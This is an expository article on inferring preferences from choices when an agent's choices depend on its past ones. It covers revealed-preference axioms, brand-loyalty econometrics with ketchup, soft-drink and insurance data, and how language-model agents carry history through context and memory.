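# Inferring the preferences of AI agents whose choices depend on their past choices

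## What choices can reveal, and how an agent's history gets in the way

Revealed preference is a method economists use to infer what an agent prefers from what it chooses. A shopper who takes the larger of two loaves at the same price gives some evidence of preferring the larger. With enough such choices, an observer can often build a ranking that accounts for all of them and use it to predict new ones. The agent can be a person, a household or a piece of software. Researchers now apply the method to language models, the systems behind chatbots and AI agents, by offering them goods, gambles or tasks and recording which they take.

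Inferring preferences from choices requires assuming that the same ranking lies behind every choice in the record, which the observer can rarely check. This assumption is harder to rely on when an agent chooses repeatedly, because each choice changes the agent's situation. It might leave the agent with a full cupboard, or with a page of text describing what it just did, and the next choice may depend on that as well as on the options. An observer who overlooks this can mistake a habit for a preference, or call an agent incoherent when its choices vary only because they depend on earlier ones.

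### From a choice to a ranking

Paul Samuelson proposed the approach in 1938. At the time, economists explained demand by utility, which nobody could observe. Samuelson wanted to start from choices and drop "the last vestiges of the utility analysis". The philosopher Guala, in *Preferences*, traces the phrase "revealed preference" to an article Samuelson published in 1948 and notes that it does not occur in the 1938 article.

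A consumer who chooses bundle x when bundle y was also available, for example because y cost less, reveals a preference for x over y (Demuynck and Hjertstrand, 2019, *Samuelson's Approach to Revealed Preference Theory*). The inference depends on y having been available. Someone who buys an orange at a stall with no apples left does not reveal whether they prefer oranges to apples. Budgets are convenient because prices and total spending determine exactly what else the consumer could have bought.

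The agent buys bundle xₜ at prices pₜ in observation t. Both are lists with one number per good, and pₜ·x is the cost of a bundle x at those prices (price times quantity, added up over the goods). If pₜ·xₜ ≥ pₜ·x, the agent could have afforded x but took xₜ instead. Economists write this as xₜ R x, "xₜ is revealed preferred to x". If x was strictly cheaper, so that pₜ·xₜ > pₜ·x, they write xₜ P x, and the preference is strict. An agent that always likes a bit more of something could then have bought x plus a little extra, which it would have liked better than x alone. It chose xₜ instead, so it must strictly prefer xₜ to x.

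Under Samuelson's weak axiom, two choices must not contradict each other. If xₜ R xₛ and the two bundles differ, then xₛ R xₜ must not hold. In terms of costs, if pₜ·xₜ ≥ pₜ·xₛ for these bundles, then pₛ·xₛ < pₛ·xₜ must also hold.

Checking pairs is not enough, though. An agent might choose A over B, B over C and C over A. No two of those choices conflict, and still no ranking fits them. Houthakker's strong axiom, from 1950, therefore rules out circles of any length. But Samuelson and Houthakker both assumed that the economist knows the consumer's entire demand function, meaning what the consumer would buy at every possible price. Afriat in 1967 took up the realistic case, a finite list of purchases, and Varian later gave Afriat's condition its present name, the generalized axiom of revealed preference, or GARP. It requires that there be no chain

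x₁ R x₂ R … R xₙ with xₙ P x₁.

A circle of ties is allowed. A circle with even one strict step in it is not.

To rationalise a set of purchases is to find a ranking or utility function that places each purchased bundle at least as high as everything else the agent could have afforded. By Afriat's theorem, which Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah (2024), in *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles*, set out with a proof, four statements about a finite set of purchases are equivalent:

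1. A locally non-satiated ranking rationalises the data. (Non-satiated: however close to a bundle one looks, there is a better one nearby.)
2. The data satisfy GARP.
3. There are numbers uₜ, and positive numbers λₜ, such that uₛ ≤ uₜ + λₜ pₜ·(xₛ − xₜ) for every pair of observations s and t.
4. A continuous, concave and strictly increasing utility function rationalises the data.

It is easy to show that choices explained by a utility function U contain no forbidden chain, since such a chain would give U(x₁) ≥ U(x₂) ≥ … ≥ U(xₙ) > U(x₁), which is impossible. More surprisingly, the absence of such chains guarantees that a well-behaved utility function explains the choices. The proof uses the numbers in the third statement, where uₜ is the utility of the bundle bought at t and λₜ is what an extra unit of money was worth to the agent at that moment. Given these numbers, which linear programming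 can find quickly, one such utility function is U(x) = minₜ [uₜ + λₜ pₜ·(x − xₜ)].

The utility function that the theorem provides is usually one of many that fit the same purchases. The theorem also requires the non-satiation assumption, which rules out a consumer who is indifferent between all bundles. Dziewulski and colleagues point out that without this assumption every data set would pass the test, because such a consumer could have bought anything.

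### Two purchases that no ranking explains

An agent buys two goods on two occasions. At prices (1,2) it buys 2 units of the first good and 4 of the second. At prices (2,1) it buys 4 of the first and 2 of the second.

| Prices | Cost of (2,4) | Cost of (4,2) | Bought |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1,2) | 10 | 8 | (2,4) |
| (2,1) | 8 | 10 | (4,2) |

On the first occasion the agent chose (2,4) although (4,2) was strictly cheaper, so (2,4) P (4,2). On the second occasion it chose (4,2) although (2,4) was strictly cheaper, so (4,2) P (2,4). These choices violate both the weak axiom and GARP. Afriat's inequalities therefore have no solution. They would require u₂ ≤ u₁ − 2λ₁ and u₁ ≤ u₂ − 2λ₂, and adding the two gives 0 ≤ −2(λ₁ + λ₂), which is impossible when both λs are positive.

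The contradiction costs the consumer money. *Revealed preference with optimal transport* (Lanier, Polisson and Quah, 2026) opens with the same example at half the quantities. In each period, a trader who knows the consumer's plans sells the consumer the more expensive bundle and buys the cheaper one on the market. After two periods, the trader has the same stock as at the start and 2 dollars more. At the quantities in the table, the profit is 4 dollars.

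Coherent preferences can explain this agent's choices, even though it buys more of whichever good is expensive at the time. Lanier and colleagues also study consumers who act on outdated prices, and that model fits the example. Suppose the two price lists alternate week by week and the agent always goes by last week's. In the first week it has (2,1) in mind, and at those prices (2,4) costs 8 and (4,2) costs 10. It buys (2,4), thinking it is the cheaper bundle, but ends up paying 10. In the second week the same thing happens with the two goods swapped. If we rerun the test with the prices the agent had in mind, the violation disappears. With a and b for the quantities of the two goods, the utility function U(a,b) = min(a + 2b, 2a + b) rationalises both purchases. The agent has ordinary tastes but acts on prices carried over from the previous week.

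So a violation of GARP shows that at least one of the observer's assumptions is false. These include the observer's beliefs about the prices and options, as well as the assumption that the agent has a single stable ranking. The subscript t is only a label, so putting the purchases in a different order doesn't change the result of the test. Two purchases made a year apart are treated as choices based on the same ranking.

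### Letting the past into the choice

Write c(A) for what an agent chooses from a set of options A. With one stable ranking, c(A) is whatever stands highest in A, and there is nothing more to know. An agent with a past needs a second argument, c(A,h), where the history h is everything the agent carries into the choice from earlier steps. Its choices show path dependence if there are two histories h and h′ and a set of options A such that

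c(A,h) ≠ c(A,h′).

The same agent chooses differently from the same options. Language models pick their words partly at random, so for them the definition has to use probabilities. The chance of choosing some option from A must be different after h than after h′. A single pair of mismatched answers is very weak evidence of such a difference.

In the history of technology, *path dependence* means that small early choices reinforce themselves until they are hard to undo. The QWERTY keyboard is the usual example. *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (2026), a study of how people settle into ways of using chatbots, uses the term in this sense. The definition above is broader because it doesn't require early choices to become hard to undo, so it also covers an agent that avoids whatever it chose last time.

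GARP, the standard test, is poor at detecting path dependence. It can miss even the plainest case, in which an agent facing the same prices and budget chooses differently after different histories. Suppose that at the earlier prices of (1,2), with 10 to spend, the agent buys (2,4) after one history and (6,2) after another. Both bundles cost exactly 10, so each is revealed preferred to the other, but neither strictly. GARP is therefore satisfied, and the fitted utility function makes the agent indifferent between the two. The strong axiom would flag these choices because it does not allow ties between different bundles.

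Letting the ranking vary freely with the history h does not help either. If every observation has its own history, an observer can assign each history a ranking that puts the chosen bundle on top, so any record of choices will fit. Assuming that the consumer is indifferent between all bundles has the same problem. Economists who test for habits therefore have to restrict how past purchases can affect the ranking.

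Today's choice can resemble yesterday's for several different reasons. A commuter who drove to work yesterday, for example, might drive again today even though the train is running.

- Changed tastes: yesterday's drive made the commuter like driving more, so the ranking itself has moved.
- Switching costs: the commuter likes the two equally well as before, but changing to the train now would mean a trip to the ticket office that carrying on by car does not.
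- Commitment: on Sunday the commuter resolved to drive all week, and keeps to that although a fresh decision this morning would favour the train.
- New information: yesterday the commuter found out that the roadworks are over, and wants exactly what they wanted before, which is to arrive early.
- Mere repetition: the commuter has always preferred the car and would have driven today whatever happened yesterday.

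The last case involves no path dependence, yet a log of the commuter's journeys would look the same in all five cases. The problem gets worse with many commuters, because lasting differences in taste between people (stable heterogeneity) make choices repeat, just as a causal effect of the last choice (state dependence) does. Researchers who study brand loyalty face the same problem.

New information undermines the inference even for a single choice. Guala describes two diners who make the same choice despite having opposite preferences. Tony prefers Pizza Vesuvio to Pizza Bella Napoli but goes to Bella Napoli because he believes Vesuvio is closed tonight. Vincent believes both are open and goes to Bella Napoli because he prefers it. Tony's belief may come from his history, for example if he walked past a dark Vesuvio an hour earlier. An observer could infer the diners' preferences if they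 knew their beliefs, or their beliefs if they knew their preferences, but can infer neither from the visit to Bella Napoli alone.

This is a problem of identification, the question of whether the data could, even in principle, single out one explanation among those under consideration. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, calls it the defining challenge for econometricians, who mostly work with choices they did not arrange. Researchers in reinforcement learning, where software learns by trial and error, have traditionally controlled the process that generates their data and could rerun it as often as they liked. Nobody can observe how the same commuter would have chosen on the same morning if the previous day had been different. An experimenter can vary the previous day's experience across groups of commuters and compare averages, which is useful but compares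 different people. With a software agent, a researcher can rerun the same agent in the same situation with a different history and compare its choices directly.

### What a language-model agent carries with it

A language model responds to the text it receives, called its context. OpenAI's *Conversation state*, a guide for developers, describes each request to a model as "independent and stateless". A conversation works because the earlier messages are sent again with each new one. OpenAI can store these messages for the developer, along with the model's tool calls (such as requests to run a search or a program) and their results. In the simplest case, then, a model "remembers" an earlier choice because a program has added the text of that choice to its context again.

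Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes a service for agents that work for hours. The service separates a log of everything that has happened, a harness (the program that calls the model and passes on its tool calls), and a sandbox where the model runs code and edits files. The model's context can differ from the log because long jobs overflow the context window, the most text a model can handle at once. The harness may therefore replace old messages with a summary or remove old tool results, and the model may write notes to memory files that it can consult in later sessions. An observer with the complete log can still be wrong about h, because the log may record a choice that is no longer in the context, or is mentioned there only briefly in a summary.

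Such an agent's history is therefore stored in its context, any memory files and the state of its environment, such as half-written code or the shares it holds. A fresh context, meaning a new conversation with no record of earlier choices, clears only the first of these. VentureBeat's *Anthropic says it solved the long running AI agent problem* quotes the company as writing that each new session "begins with no memory of what came before". This is true of the conversation, but a coding agent that starts a new session in yesterday's folder still finds yesterday's code there, and continuing it is less work than starting over. To remove the effects of history from a preference test, the experimenter must also withhold the memory files and reset the environment. The model's trained weights and its instructions remain, but they can't explain a difference between two runs that share them.

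Besides erasing an agent's history, an experimenter can copy or change it. OpenAI's service lets a developer continue one earlier response in several ways, in effect copying an agent with its past intact and offering each copy something different. OpenAI's guide also explains how to construct a past conversation by hand, so a developer can insert a choice the model never made and see what it does next. None of this is possible with a person. However, the service encrypts the model's private reasoning before returning it, so an outside experimenter can replay or omit that part of the history but cannot rewrite it.

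*Do Language Models Mix?* (Foster, 2026) uses a design of this kind with six models. Each model is told to choose between two letters, picking one with a stated probability that takes nine values from 1 in 100 to 99 in 100. In one version, the prompt lists the model's previous choices in order. In the other, the same sequence of decisions runs without the list. This comparison changes h while holding the options and the stated probability fixed, as the definition of path dependence requires. Even with the list, the models did not reliably match the stated probabilities. Because the task has no prizes, it measures whether a model can follow an instruction to randomise and shows little about what the model prefers, but the same design can be applied directly to choices between goods or tasks.

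Another of Foster's results shows that reordering the same options can change an agent's choice. In a game where both actions offered equal prizes, Gemma 4, an open-weight model, chose the first-listed action in all 1,440 of its replies when it reasoned before answering. Because Foster had reversed the order in half the prompts, the model chose each action equally often overall, which looked like random choice. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, also found large biases towards one position in several of the 20 models they tested, and corrected for them. Unless experimenters hold order and labels fixed, or balance them across histories, they can mistake the effect of a layout change for an effect of the agent's history.

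Correcting a model's history also doesn't erase it. *Lost with a Map* (2026) tested eight models in conversations that gave one value for something and later replaced it with another. The researchers hid the original mention of each value in turn and measured how much the model's output changed. At the update, all eight models depended more on the new mention than the old one. Four turns later, four models no longer showed a detectable difference in that direction, and the other four depended more on the old mention, even though the conversation had explicitly replaced that value. Telling an agent to disregard its earlier choice therefore doesn't give an experimenter a fresh context.

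*Old Habits Die Hard* (2026) offers weaker evidence for the same kind of influence. Across 100 generated conversations, a model gave both types of response to some repeated questions, such as refusing in one conversation and answering in another. The conversations were artificial strings of similar questions. Models also sample their words, so some of this variation would occur even after identical conversations. Attributing all of it to history would require rerunning each conversation many times.

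### Disposition or state of mind

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) treats a preference as a subjective comparative evaluation, in which an agent rates one thing above another. Samuelson's early proposal was to define preferences by choices, without reference to the mind, but most economists have not gone that far. In *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, Dietrich and List (2012) distinguish behaviourists, who think talk of preferences only re-describes how an agent is disposed to behave, from mentalists, who think it captures something real.

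Guala takes neither side, and treats a preference as a disposition to choose that depends on the agent's beliefs. Very different mechanisms can produce this disposition, such as a human brain or a committee's voting rule. A disposition is also more than a record of behaviour. Just as sugar is soluble even when dry, an agent can prefer tea to coffee even when offered neither.

Here "preference" means a disposition to choose one thing over another. Wang and colleagues use the same definition for language models, which lets them study what a model chooses without first settling whether it is conscious or feels pleasure. A preference in this sense need not be stable, and *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) tests for stability before estimating anything.

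History complicates even this modest notion of preference. Suppose a model picks task X over task Y in a fresh context, but picks Y whenever its context shows that it has just done Y. It has two dispositions, one for each history, and nothing in the definition makes the fresh-context disposition more genuine. That disposition is easier to measure, but a person who leaves an agent running for a week will mostly be dealing with the other one, so a claim about what an agent prefers has to include the histories for which it holds.

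## Shoppers who keep buying the same brand

Economists who study brand loyalty mostly have to work with the purchases households happened to make, which market-research firms have recorded in bulk since the 1980s. Households in these records often buy the same brand again. *Identification of Average Marginal Effects in Fixed Effects Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (Aguirregabiria and Carro, 2021) uses a dataset from Sioux Falls, South Dakota, that covers the ketchup purchases of 996 households over 123 weeks from 1986 to 1988. Del Monte made up 12% of all purchases, but households that had just bought Del Monte chose it again on their next ketchup purchase 34% of the time.

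A household may keep buying Del Monte because each purchase makes it more likely to buy the brand again, or because it liked Del Monte all along, in which case a purchase mostly identifies a household that would have kept buying it anyway. James Heckman distinguished the first explanation, state dependence, from the second, stable heterogeneity, in *Heterogeneity and State Dependence* (1981), a chapter in a book on labour markets, where people who have been out of work are more likely to be out of work later. Psychologists have had the same trouble separating the two explanations in experiments on whether choosing something makes people like it more.

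A shop considering a sale needs to know whether customers keep buying a brand because they bought it before, which is state dependence, or simply because they prefer it. Under state dependence, a week of discounted Del Monte wins customers who stay after the price goes back up. If only tastes matter, those customers leave when the discount ends. The distinction also matters for inferring preferences from purchase records, because a household that has bought the same brand ten times might love it, or might have chosen it by chance the first time and kept buying it out of habit.

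### A taste term and a last-choice term

The usual model gives household i a utility for brand j on purchase occasion t:

Uᵢⱼₜ = αᵢⱼ + γⱼ·Lᵢⱼₜ + β·pⱼₜ + εᵢⱼₜ

Here αᵢⱼ is the household's lasting taste for the brand. L equals 1 if the household bought brand j last time and 0 otherwise, so γⱼ is the boost brand j gets from being the last one bought. The price is p, and β, normally negative, measures how much price matters. The last term, ε, is random and changes on every occasion, as a passing mood would.

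The household buys whichever brand has the highest utility. If the ε terms are independent and follow what statisticians call a type I extreme value distribution, the probability of buying brand j is

exp(Vⱼ) / Σₖ exp(Vₖ),

where Vⱼ is the utility without its chance element. This is a logit model. Its coefficients act on odds, so a γ of 1.5 multiplies the odds of the last brand by e^1.5, or about 4.5.

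With pure stable heterogeneity, every γ is zero and the αs differ between households. With pure state dependence, all households have the same αs and γ is positive. But Dubé, Hitsch and Rossi (2009) point out in *State Dependence and Alternative Explanations for Consumer Inertia* that a bonus for repeating a purchase is equivalent to a psychological cost of switching, so the model can't distinguish a habit that changes tastes from a switching cost that leaves them unchanged.

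### Two populations with the same repeat rate

Suppose two brands, A and B, sell at the same constant price. In one population, half the shoppers buy A 90% of the time and the other half buy it 10% of the time, regardless of what they bought before. Each shopper repeats the previous purchase with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82.

In the other population, all shoppers are alike and none prefers either brand. Each is equally likely to buy A or B first, and then repeats the last purchase with probability 0.82.

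Over two purchases, both populations produce AA 41% of the time, BB 41%, and AB and BA 9% each, so they are indistinguishable. An economist who fitted the logit without taste terms would estimate γ as ln(0.82/0.18), about 1.52, for both. That is correct for the second population, but the true γ in the first is zero.

The third purchase distinguishes the two populations. Suppose a shopper has bought A and then B. In the population with tastes, this shopper is equally likely to prefer A but have bought B on the second trip, or to prefer B but have bought A on the first, so the chance of buying A next is 0.50. In the population with habits, the next purchase depends only on the last one, which was B, so the chance of A is 0.18.

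| First three purchases | Tastes only | Last choice only |
|---|---|---|
| AAA | 0.365 | 0.336 |
| AAB | 0.045 | 0.074 |
| ABA | 0.045 | 0.016 |
| ABB | 0.045 | 0.074 |

The four sequences that start with B mirror these. Habits make ABA rare because it takes two switches. With fixed tastes, only the number of As and Bs affects the probability, so AAB and ABA are equally likely.

Real shoppers are harder to sort because they probably have both tastes and habits, and their tastes don't fall into two neat groups. The 0.50 in the example depends on the population being evenly balanced. If every shopper bought A 18% of the time regardless of past purchases, the chance of returning to A after buying A and then B would be 0.18, the same as in the habit population, even though no shopper had a habit. Other frequencies would distinguish the two populations, but in general, how much of a pattern to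 attribute to habit depends on the full distribution of tastes, which nobody observes.

Getting that spread wrong can greatly distort the estimated effect of the last choice. Aguirregabiria and Carro simulated samples of 1,000 agents making four choices each, with widely varying tastes and a true last-choice coefficient of 1. A model that ignored the differences in taste gave an average estimate of 3.25. When the true coefficient was −1, so that agents tended to avoid what they had just chosen, the same model gave +1.72, wrongly implying that they tended to repeat it. A model that allowed for two types of agent, instead of the continuous spread used in the simulation, came closer but was still off, with estimates of 1.49 when the true coefficient was 1 and −0.36 when it was −1.

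Aguirregabiria and Carro also explain why positive state dependence is harder to measure than negative state dependence. Stable tastes and habits both lead people to repeat their choices, but stable tastes don't lead them to alternate.

### The record starts in the middle

Shoppers had tastes before the record began, and these tastes influenced the first purchase in it. Econometricians call the resulting trouble the initial-conditions problem.

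In the population with tastes and no habits, 90% of shoppers whose first recorded purchase is A are A-lovers, and 82% of the group buy A next. A researcher who knows about the two types but assumes that the first purchase is unrelated to them would expect half of this group to be A-lovers and, if there are no habits, half of the group to buy A next. To explain the actual figure of 82%, the researcher has to conclude, wrongly, that buying A first made shoppers more likely to buy it again.

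Researchers who use random effects deal with this by assuming a shape for the distribution of tastes and for how tastes relate to the first purchase. Aguirregabiria, Gu and Luo (2018) explain in *Sufficient Statistics for Unobserved Heterogeneity in Structural Dynamic Logit Models* that the data cannot identify that joint distribution without such restrictions, but that the estimate of state dependence can be badly off if the restrictions are wrong.

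The problem fades only slowly as the record gets longer, even though the first purchase becomes one of many. In simulations and in real shopping panels, Simonov, Dubé and colleagues (2019), in *State-Dependent Demand Estimation with Initial Conditions Correction*, found that popular simple fixes could bias the state-dependence estimate by a factor of 2 to 2.5. According to Aguirregabiria (2022), in *Dynamic demand for differentiated products with fixed-effects unobserved heterogeneity*, biases of this size appeared even with more than three or four years of shopping history. Simonov and colleagues propose estimating the unrecorded starting points along with the other unknowns.

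### Margarine, orange juice and three kinds of inertia

Dubé, Hitsch and Rossi (2010) make the best-known case for real state dependence in the supermarket in *State dependence and alternative explanations for consumer inertia*. They studied purchases of margarine and refrigerated orange juice, and still found inertia after letting tastes vary flexibly between households.

*State Dependence and Alternative Explanations for Consumer Inertia* also considers a less obvious explanation, that temporary tastes make the random terms in the logit correlated from one trip to the next. For example, a household with a guest who likes a certain juice might buy it four times in a row and then stop. None of those purchases would have caused the next, and the household's lasting taste would have had little effect on them. The paper reports that correlated taste shocks of this kind do not explain the inertia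 in these data, so at least part of it comes from the earlier purchases themselves.

Dubé and colleagues compared three explanations for how earlier purchases lead a household to buy the same brand again. With loyalty, buying or consuming the product raises the household's utility from buying it again. With search, the household would happily take another brand but doesn't look for one because looking takes effort. With learning, the household has found out what its usual brand is like but is unsure about the rest.

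These explanations can be tested because they have different implications. If inertia comes from the effort of searching, it should weaken when a rival brand is easy to find, such as on an end-of-aisle display. If it comes from learning, it should fade as the household gains experience, since a household that has tried every margarine in the shop has little left to learn. If it comes from loyalty, it need not weaken in either case. Dubé and colleagues found the data consistent with loyalty, but not with search or learning.

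Whether repeat buyers are loyal or merely uninformed matters for pricing, because it changes firms' incentives. For anyone inferring preferences, loyalty, learning and search also differ in what a repeated purchase reveals. If shoppers are still learning about the products, the ranking they would give if fully informed can stay the same while their beliefs change. If they have to search for products, they may never have considered the other brands, so it is doubtful that those brands were available in the sense that revealed preference requires. Past purchases enter the utility of buying the brand only if shoppers are loyal.

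The loyalty effect survived these tests, but its size is less certain. The tests still relied on assumptions about tastes, and even flexible assumptions don't by themselves establish how tastes relate to the first recorded purchase. Dubé, Hitsch and Rossi were among the researchers who later measured the initial-conditions bias.

### Staying with last year's insurance

Groceries are cheap and mistakes with them hardly matter, but people in the United States also tend to keep the same health insurance plan, even though insurance is expensive. Handel (2014), in *Nudging people with better information may actually hurt health insurance markets*, studied the plan choices of 8,000 employees at one company.

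Premiums for comprehensive insurance rose one year. Employees who joined that year had no previous plan with the company and chose at the new prices. Many of those who had joined a year earlier already had the comprehensive plan, which was now their default. Handel explains in the article, on a London School of Economics blog, that the two cohorts had about 1,500 employees each and were almost identical demographically. The newcomers were much less likely to choose comprehensive cover.

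This comparison avoids much of the problem with supermarket records. The two groups faced the same choice and should have had similar tastes on average, but one group had a history of past choices. Stable differences in taste could explain the gap between the groups only if people who joined the company one year apart had average tastes that differed by a similar amount, which is hard to believe.

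Handel estimated the size of the effect with a model that also accounts for employees' health risks and risk aversion. Employees gave up an average of $2,032 a year because of inertia. Interpreted as a switching cost, this means they behaved as if changing plans cost them around $2,000, even though it only required filling in a form. A later paper on California's insurance exchange, *Inertia, Market Power, and Adverse Selection in Health Insurance*, estimated inertia costs equal to 44% of the average premium.

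The cohort comparison is strong evidence that past choices affect current ones, but much weaker evidence about why. Some people probably do dislike changing insurers. But an employee who never opened the enrolment letter would look the same in the data, and that employee's choice tells us nothing about how they would rank the plans after reading it. Handel used the term "switching costs" in the title of a 2011 working paper, *Adverse Selection and Switching Costs in Health Insurance Markets*, but wrote of "inertia" in the 2014 article, a term that implies less about why people keep their plans.

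### Making the tastes cancel

The median household in the ketchup panel made eight purchases, which is too few to avoid assumptions about tastes by estimating each household's liking for the four brands separately. Adding more households doesn't help, because each adds its own tastes to estimate, and errors in the estimated tastes carry over into the estimate of γ. Econometricians call this the incidental-parameters problem.

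Fixed-effects methods leave each household's taste unrestricted and use comparisons in which it cancels out. Gary Chamberlain showed in 1985 how to do this for a logit with two options. In this model, a household's log-odds of buying A are a if it last bought B and a + δ if it last bought A, where a is the household's taste. In the notation above, δ is the sum of γ for A and γ for B.

Now compare two histories that both start with A, AABB and ABAB. Given the first purchase, their probabilities are:

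- AABB: e^(a+δ) / [(1 + e^(a+δ))² (1 + e^a)]
- ABAB: e^a / [(1 + e^(a+δ))² (1 + e^a)]

The denominators are the same and the household's taste cancels, so AABB is e^δ times as likely as ABAB. This ratio is the same for every household, whatever its taste, so it also holds for any mixture of households. The probability of the first purchase cancels too, because both histories begin with A, and this solves the initial-conditions problem. The economist only has to count how many households followed each path. The two paths are equally common in the example with fixed tastes, while AABB is about 21 times as common as ABAB in the habit population.

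The fixed-effects method discards a lot of data. A household that buys A every time adds nothing to the estimates, because a strong taste for A and a strong habit would explain its purchases equally well. With less data to use, the estimates are less precise than those from a random-effects model whose assumptions are right. Aguirregabiria and Carro found in simulations that the fixed-effects estimates were close to the truth on average for every distribution of tastes they tried, but that the estimates varied more from sample to sample.

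A good estimate of the coefficient isn't enough to tell how much the last purchase matters, because the effect also depends on shoppers' tastes. Someone who already buys Heinz 99% of the time can't become much more likely to buy it. In the simulations with a true coefficient of 1, choosing an option last time raised the chance of choosing it again by 23 percentage points when everyone had the same taste, and by 11 points when tastes varied widely. Aguirregabiria and Carro showed how to recover the average effect without knowing the distribution of tastes, and applied the method to the ketchup data.

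| Brand | Share of all purchases | Bought again by households that had just bought it | Predicted share if every household had just bought it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heinz | 66.7% | 79.0% | 67.4% |
| Hunt's | 15.6% | 32.3% | 17.5% |
| Del Monte | 12.2% | 34.1% | 13.2% |
| Store brand | 5.5% | 27.2% | 7.4% |

If everybody had just bought Del Monte, its share of the next purchases would rise by about one percentage point, so nearly all of the 22-point gap between its repeat rate and its market share comes from taste. For both Heinz and Del Monte, the effect of the last purchase is too small to distinguish from zero. Aguirregabiria and Carro contrast this with earlier random-effects studies on similar data. They justify leaving prices out of their model by arguing that prices in these shops stayed at the regular level for long periods.

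Prices complicate the cancelling trick because the two histories must differ only in the order of purchases. Older methods needed occasions on which prices were nearly the same. Dano, Honoré and Weidner (2026) removed this restriction in *Dynamic Panel Multinomial Logit Models*. They reshuffle a household's purchases across time and compute the ratio between the model's probabilities for the original and reshuffled orders. Taste contributes the same amount to both probabilities, since its contribution depends only on what the household bought, not when. They use these ratios to build expressions that average to zero at the true coefficients, whatever the tastes and prices. The method can only use households with at least four purchases.

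They applied this to 47,933 soft-drink purchases by 8,100 American households in 2019, sorted into five categories such as cola and citrus. Households repeated the previous category 59% of the time. A logit model without individual taste terms gave last-choice coefficients between 1.5 and 2.5. Adding these terms as fixed effects lowered the coefficients to between 0.02 and 0.29. For cola, the coefficient fell from 1.52 to 0.14, which means that a previous cola purchase multiplies the odds of another by 1.15 rather than 4.6. The price coefficient was about −0.11 in both models. Leaving out individual tastes therefore made little difference to the estimated response to prices, but it inflated the habit coefficient for cola about tenfold.

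These are flavours rather than brands, so a household loyal to one maker's cola would show up only as a cola drinker. The result also doesn't contradict the loyalty found in margarine and orange juice, which are different products. Still, in both fixed-effects studies, most of the apparent habit disappears when researchers stop assuming a particular distribution of tastes, and a small effect remains, at least for some products.

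The fixed-effects logit assumes that every household has the same γ and that only the most recent purchase matters. Aguirregabiria describes work by Kong, Dubé and Daljord that allows much more variety, including differences between households in switching costs. With that variety allowed, purchase records without an experiment give only a range of possible values for state dependence.

### Does the order of purchases matter?

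The three-purchase example suggests a test that doesn't require a logit model. If each shopper has fixed probabilities and every purchase is a separate draw from them, AAB, ABA and BAA should be equally common. Statisticians call a sequence exchangeable when reordering it doesn't change its probability. In the example, each of these histories has probability 0.045 under fixed tastes, but under habits the probabilities are 0.074, 0.016 and 0.074.

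de Paula and Tamer (2026), in *Stochastic Potential Choices and Outcomes*, derive the condition for settings where circumstances change. Only periods with the same circumstances may trade places, so a purchase during a sale can swap with another purchase during the same kind of sale but not with one at full price. If the frequencies still depend on the order, the assumption of stable and independent choices is false.

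They state that a rejection shows little beyond that. State dependence breaks exchangeability, but so do the passing phases that Dubé and colleagues worried about and lasting changes in the person. If a household gives up sugar in June, its cola purchases will be bunched in the first half of the year, even if no purchase caused another.

Skipping the test can also mislead. De Paula and Tamer define an index that, under their assumptions, measures how much of the variation in choices comes from lasting differences between people. It equals 0.64 in the population of A-lovers and B-lovers. The same formula also gives 0.64 for two consecutive purchases in the habit population, although all of those shoppers are identical.

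Passing the test does not rule out habits either. Imagine a shopper who picks a brand by drawing a ball from an urn that starts with one A and one B, then returns the ball along with another of the same kind. Each purchase of A makes later purchases of A more likely, so the shopper's choices are state dependent. Yet AAB, ABA and BAA each have probability 1/12. This model is known as Pólya's urn, and a population of such shoppers produces the same distribution of purchase records as a population without habits in which each shopper has a fixed probability of choosing A, with those probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 100%. We could not distinguish the two populations however many records we had. We can use the logit to distinguish habits from tastes only because it assumes that habits depend on the last purchase, whereas in the urn every past purchase counts equally.

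### Past choices as clues

Someone who watches a shopper from the first population buy A should raise their estimate of the probability that the shopper will buy A next time from 50% to 82%. The estimate changes only because the observer has learned more about the shopper, whose own probability of buying A was 90% or 10% all along.

Dynamic random utility, a theory that Frick, Iijima and Strzalecki published in 2019, builds on this idea. *Stochastic Choice with Distribution-Dependent Preferences* (Pramanik, 2026) describes it as a theory in which decision-makers know their current preferences while the analyst sees only their choices. Preferences may change over time, and today's may depend on last month's in any way. But the theory assumes that choices don't affect how preferences develop, so past choices predict later ones only because they carry information about taste. A household may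 even be learning how much it likes something, as long as what it learns doesn't depend on what it buys.

The theory allows tastes to drift, so it covers the household that went off sugar in June and is compatible with many records that fail the exchangeability test. No matter how strongly its past purchases predict its future ones, such a household shows no path dependence in the sense defined earlier, because a different earlier purchase would not have changed its next choice.

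Pramanik studies the opposite case, in which behaviour feeds back into preferences. In one example, investors infer the general mood from the market's trades, and that mood then changes what they want. Pramanik proves that dynamic random utility cannot represent some patterns of choice with this kind of feedback, so data could in principle rule the theory out.

A more direct test is to change what people buy for a reason unrelated to taste. Under dynamic random utility, a forced purchase should have no bearing on later purchases, because it carries no information about what the household likes. If buying a brand creates a habit, the household should be more likely to buy that brand again. *Identifying State Dependence in Brand Choice* uses hurricanes, when shops ran out of stock and people had to take other brands. Immediately after the hurricane, purchases returned to their earlier path,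 and the researchers could not reject the hypothesis of no state dependence. When they applied the common method to the same product category, using a discrete-choice model and ordinary price changes over time, they did find a positive effect. The hurricane result doesn't prove that there is no effect, and habits may not form from buying whatever is left on the shelf before a storm. But the hurricane comparison needs fewer assumptions about tastes than the common method.

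## Households and smokers with habits

Economists can also test for habits without choosing a formula for utility, by checking whether any utility function with habits could have produced all of a household's purchases. They test each household separately, so tastes can differ between households in any way. However, almost any purchases may fit, even when economists limit how the past can affect tastes.

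### A smoker who thinks ahead

In a habit-formation model, a household's utility depends on what it consumes now and on how much of certain goods it consumed before. If only the previous period matters, utility in period t is

u(cₜ, aₜ, aₜ₋₁),

where a is the habit-forming good, say tobacco, and c is everything else. The function u stays the same over time, but aₜ₋₁ changes, and with it how much the household wants tobacco today.

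In *A Theory of Rational Addiction*, Becker and Murphy (1988) let all past consumption affect current choices through a stock that grows with each cigarette and decays over time. Their addict is rational in the sense of maximising lifetime utility while foreseeing how today's smoking will affect later wants and health. The addict weighs the pleasure of a cigarette against its full price, which is the market price plus the money value of the future harm. For a good with later benefits, the full price is below the market price.

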